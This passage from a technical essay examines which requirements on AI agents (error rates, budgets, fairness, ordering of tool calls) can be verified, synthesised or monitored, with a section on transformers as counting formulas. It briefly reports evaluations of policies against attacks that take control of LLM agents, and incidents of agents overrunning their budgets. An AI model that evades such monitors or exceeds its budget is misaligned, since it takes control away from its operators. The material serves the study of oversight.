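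This version of the response time allows only one wait at a time. If up to five complaints can wait at once, the state can store their number and subtract it at every step. With an unlimited queue, the amount subtracted at one step has no upper bound, so the translation fails.

An algorithm checking the review reserve only has to look for a reachable cycle that lowers the credit. The support agent has such a cycle because it can answer questions forever, so no starting credit is large enough. The error rate requirement can be expressed in LTLlim, and synthesis for it is decidable even when it is combined with any plain LTL formula.

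A writer can check several requirements one after another, because all runs satisfy "φ and ψ" exactly when they all satisfy φ and all satisfy ψ. Synthesis can't be split up this way, because one controller has to meet all the requirements at once. In practice, a writer can replace the error rate with the running record, which implies it. The cap and the window then become part of the states, and the other totals become reserves. This gives an energy parity game, in which finite memory is enough if the algorithm may choose the starting reserves.

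If the running record starts with a reserve of 38, the agent may be up to two violations behind at any time. The running average can therefore be below 95 per cent early on, but the limit on the long-run error rate still holds. This method misses controllers that reach 95 per cent only in the limit and fall further and further behind on the way.

### Replacing the conditional promise and the trade

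For the conditional promise, suppose the agent has two modes for accuracy, *strict* and *relaxed*, and two for money, *frugal* and *generous*:

Rules = (strict → Avg(ok) < 0.95) ∧ (relaxed → Avg(ok) ≥ 0.95) ∧ (frugal → Avg(spend) > 0.5) ∧ (generous → Avg(spend) ≤ 0.5)

The promise G Rules → F review is equivalent to F(¬Rules ∨ review). This has the same form as F(¬Proper ∨ halt), the LTL formula that encodes two-counter machines. The rules use inequalities instead of exact tests, but a structure can compensate by lowering a total by one unit before a test and restoring it afterwards. Checking is therefore undecidable, and so is synthesis, because checking is the special case of synthesis in which the environment makes all the choices.

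Three similar statements are decidable:

| Replacement | Compared with the promise | What the writer loses |
|---|---|---|
| F review | stronger | It rejects agents that skip the review only when they break their own rules. |
| G(the two rules about Avg(ok)) → F review | stronger | It rejects agents that need the spending rules to keep the promise. |
| G(Avg(ok) ≥ 0.95 ∧ Avg(spend) ≤ 0.5) → (G(¬strict ∧ ¬frugal) → F review) | weaker | It promises nothing once an average leaves its range or the agent enters the strict or frugal mode. |

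`F review` is plain LTL, so it can also be used for synthesis. The version with two rules compares one average with one constant. This needs only a single sum, and CTL with a single sum is decidable. The weaker version is an implication: if two conditions on averages hold, then a plain LTL formula must hold.

The trade is easy to check, but it joins lower and upper limit averages with "or", and Velner proved synthesis undecidable for that combination. His proof uses ten numbers on each arrow, so it does not settle whether synthesis is easier for specifications as short as this one.

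Writing LimInfAvg(review) ≥ 0.25 instead of LimSupAvg(review) ≥ 0.25 avoids the problem. All three conditions then have the same form, and an algorithm can find the winner. The new specification is stronger and excludes controllers whose share of reviews swings between, say, 5 and 25 per cent in ever longer stretches, but few shops would want such a controller.

Alternatively, the shop can try each side of the "or" separately, which can miss controllers that choose a side in response to the customers.

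### Monitoring a running agent

A *monitor* is a program that reads an agent's actions as they happen. It can keep any running sum with one addition per step, so it can always check whether an assertion such as Avg(ok) ≥ 0.95 is true now. Even *Rules* is easy to evaluate at the present step. Because the monitor only has to check one finite trace, and not everything the agent might do next, undecidability doesn't arise.

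For the same reason, a monitor cannot guarantee anything about the future. It can detect that the running record has fallen below 95 per cent or that a review has taken place, but it can never confirm that such an event will not happen. It can neither confirm nor rule out a given long-run error rate, because a finite beginning has no effect on a limit average. Monitoring therefore complements model checking, since a monitor handles running totals that no model checker for LTL can handle in general, while a model checker handles limit averages.

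A more advanced monitor also analyses possible continuations, so that it can report a violation as soon as one is inevitable. Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*, give the example of an agent that must always hold the cheapest concert ticket offered so far. If the specification also requires the agent to end up with a particular 100-euro ticket, then as soon as the agent finds a cheaper one, no continuation can satisfy both requirements, although neither has failed yet.

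Monitoring of this kind is again undecidable, even with simple arithmetic, because checking before the first step whether any continuation satisfies the formula is the satisfiability problem. Gianola and colleagues identify decidable cases that combine linear arithmetic with references to a database, and they tested a prototype.

Monitoring languages also differ in what they can express about totals and time limits. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that LTL with past operators has no numeric aggregation, so a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window needs a finite encoding or a richer language. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) presents four rules for agents in simulated missions and checks them with MonPoly, an existing monitor. MonPoly could handle all four, whereas the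 plain version of another monitor, DejaVu, could express them only without their time windows.

### Fairness shields

A *shield* is a monitor that can also overrule the system. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) designed one for classifiers that accept or reject people one at a time, such as loan applicants. For each person, the shield receives their group, the classifier's recommendation and the penalty for changing it, then makes the final decision. After T people, the acceptance rates of the two groups may differ by at most a threshold κ, and the shield should meet this limit with the lowest expected total penalty.

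The algorithm needs only four counters, which track how many people from each group have applied so far and how many of them have been accepted. It works backwards from step T. A combination of final counts has a penalty of 0 if the gap is at most κ, and an infinite penalty otherwise. For every earlier combination, the algorithm compares the expected total penalty of following the recommendation with that of changing it, which adds a penalty of its own. The infinite penalties make the shield avoid combinations from which it could no longer guarantee a final gap of at most κ. An inaccurate estimate of who will apply can increase the shield's total penalty, but does not affect this guarantee.

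The requirement compares two ratios whose numerators and denominators all depend on the run. Comparisons like this make EFΣ undecidable when the length of runs is unlimited. If runs are limited to T steps, each counter has at most T + 1 values, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four well-known datasets, with a horizon of 100 people for equal acceptance rates and 75 for *equal opportunity*, which compares only people who deserve acceptance. Without shields, the classifiers broke the requirement in 44 per cent of cases for equal acceptance rates and 65 per cent for equal opportunity, but they never broke it with shields. Computing a shield took about 1 second for equal acceptance rates and about 1.5 seconds for equal opportunity.

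They describe the loss of accuracy as small in most cases, which is true for equal acceptance rates, where average losses were below 10 per cent. Losses were often larger for equal opportunity and exceeded 50 per cent on a German credit dataset.

A guarantee for each period doesn't add up to a guarantee over several. Suppose that in one period, one person from group A and nine from group B apply, and all are rejected. In the next, nine from A and one from B apply, and all are accepted. The acceptance rates are equal in each period, but over both periods they are 90 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. (Cano and colleagues give the general form of this example, with a misprint in the counts for the second period.)

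One remedy is to give both groups the same fixed range. If each group's acceptance rate is between 30 and 40 per cent in every period, its overall rate is too, and the gap between the groups is at most 10 points. Each ratio is then compared with constants instead of with the other ratio, the same change that restores decidability in EFΣ. This remedy requires enough applicants from both groups in every period, since with one applicant the rate can only be 0 or 100 per cent. When there were too few applicants, the shield stopped intervening, and only 83.1 per cent of runs were fair when fairness meant equal acceptance rates, and 56.4 per cent when it meant equal opportunity.

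A third design recomputes the shield at the start of each period, using the counts so far. All of its runs in the experiments were fair, but the assumption behind its guarantee held in only about half of the runs for equal opportunity.

### Totals in rule languages for agents

Recent rule languages for agents built on large language models mostly concern the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a developer can require that the agent identify a customer before it opens an order, or that it close every file it has opened. A solver checks each proposed tool call before the agent executes it. In tests on customer-service tasks, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5.

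Rules in this system can also query the state of the tools. If a developer supplies a function that returns the amount spent so far, a rule can compare it with a limit. But the system can't force an agent to meet an obligation such as closing a file. If the agent tries to stop before meeting it, the run ends with an error.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system at Google, generates a policy for each task as a regular expression over tool calls, with conditions written in Python. If a call may occur repeatedly, the policy can collect its occurrences in a list. A condition could therefore add up all earlier payments and reject the next one if the total would exceed 100. Tiffany and colleagues note that languages designed for analysis in advance restrict such conditions to keep questions decidable. Sapien evaluates its conditions only while the agent runs, so it doesn't need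 this restriction.

However, no algorithm can analyse arbitrary policies of this kind in advance. The policies also restrict only what the agent does, so an agent that stops working breaks none of them. In an evaluation that assumed an attacker fully controls the agent, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark, while simple lists of permitted tools ruled out 83 to 87 per cent. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, the policies ruled out 65 per cent and the lists 32 per cent with the one model that ran the full set.

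Languages for budgets are simpler. In the gateway described in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), each rule consists of a group of models, a time window, a threshold and an action. For example, a rule can send a warning at 90 per cent of a monthly allowance and block further requests at 100 per cent. This is a spending cap with a counter that resets each month, so it is one of the decidable cases.

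Even a cap this simple is useful. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Budgets are hard to enforce partly because the cost of a call is often known only afterwards, so *Agent libOS* reserves the maximum first and corrects the amount later. Caps also have drawbacks. In the experiments of *APEX* (2026), which lets agents pay for services within a daily budget, the policy cut total spending by 27.3 per cent, but only 52.8 per cent of requests succeeded.

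### Transformers as counting formulas

A verifier might also examine the model itself instead of a graph of its possible actions. Large language models are *transformers*, neural networks that use a mechanism called *attention* to combine information from many positions in a sequence. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses a small programming language, C-RASP, to describe what transformers can compute, and shows that C-RASP is equivalent to a temporal logic with counting.

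C-RASP's basic operation, #φ, counts the positions up to the present one at which φ is true. Formulas can compare sums and differences of these counts. For example, #ok ≥ 19·#¬ok means that at least 95 per cent of the actions so far were within policy. Another operator, "always so far", applies a test to every earlier position. C-RASP therefore has the same features that make LTL with running sums undecidable.

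Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given C-RASP program accepts any string at all, even if its operators are nested only two deep. Their proof expresses multiplication. Take the string

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY

where Y and Z are copies of y and z. It has two x's, two y's and four z's, and 2 · 2 = 4. A program can enforce this pattern for any numbers with two tests, once other tests have fixed the order of the letters. At each y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, so every block of z's is as long as the block of x's. At each Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal, which resets the difference for the next block.

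Addition is easier because a program only has to compare counts at the end. A program can express any polynomial equation in whole numbers by joining several such strings and requiring the same letter to occur equally often in each. The program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has one.

Yang and colleagues show that no algorithm can take the maximum size of a C-RASP program and compute a length N such that the program's behaviour on all strings of up to N letters determines its behaviour on all longer ones. The same is true of transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, because they recognise exactly the same languages as C-RASP. Testing such a transformer on every input up to some computed length therefore cannot guarantee in general that it handles longer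 inputs correctly.

If the transformer also rounds inside attention, such a length exists and is exponential in the transformer's size. The bound cannot be much lower, because some transformers with 32-bit numbers accept only strings with at least 2³² a's, more than four billion. Transformers that round inside attention correspond to a fragment of C-RASP in which formulas can add counts but not subtract them. LTL with counting constraints has the same boundary, for the same reason.

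C-RASP also helps predict what transformers learn. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) shows that, under an idealised model of learning, a transformer trained on short strings will handle longer ones if a C-RASP program can express the task. The paper doesn't establish how long the training strings must be. For regular languages, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether such a program exists. In its experiments, the algorithm's result predicted well whether transformers handled much longer strings.

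All these results concern transformers that accept or reject a string. A support agent also acts through tools and receives new input in return, so a proof about its transformer would still need a model of the world.

### Does finite memory make everything decidable?

Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle an algorithm can answer any of these questions by checking every state of the machine. Undecidability would then result from using idealised models with unbounded totals.

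This is a good objection for short tasks. Suppose a support conversation has at most 200 steps. The policy balance then has 4,001 possible values, from −3,800 to 200. With four states and 200 steps, there are about 3.2 million combinations, which a computer can go through in moments. The same applies to counting formulas for transformers. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that, for strings up to a given length, a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any C-RASP formula into an equivalent one in the fragment without subtraction.

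But a finite set of possibilities can still be too large to search. Two totals stored in 64 bits each have 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3.4 · 10³⁸. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of full length. Questions about such systems are decidable because the systems are finite, but the computation may take too long for anyone to get an answer.

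An infinite model can make the problem easier. An algorithm can check the review reserve by looking for a cycle that lowers the credit in a graph with four states. It doesn't list the possible totals, and its answer is valid for any number of steps. With a 64-bit counter, an algorithm would have more than 10¹⁹ totals to go through, and some answers might depend on what happens when the counter overflows.

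A fixed horizon also weakens the guarantee. A fairness shield for 100 people guarantees nothing about the 101st, and raising the horizon to 10,000 multiplies the general bound for its four counters by 100 million. A controller built for 1,000 steps may end in a state from which it can no longer meet the requirement, for instance with no credit left and a queue of customers waiting. A controller built without a horizon never reaches such a state, because it must be able to continue forever from every state it reaches.
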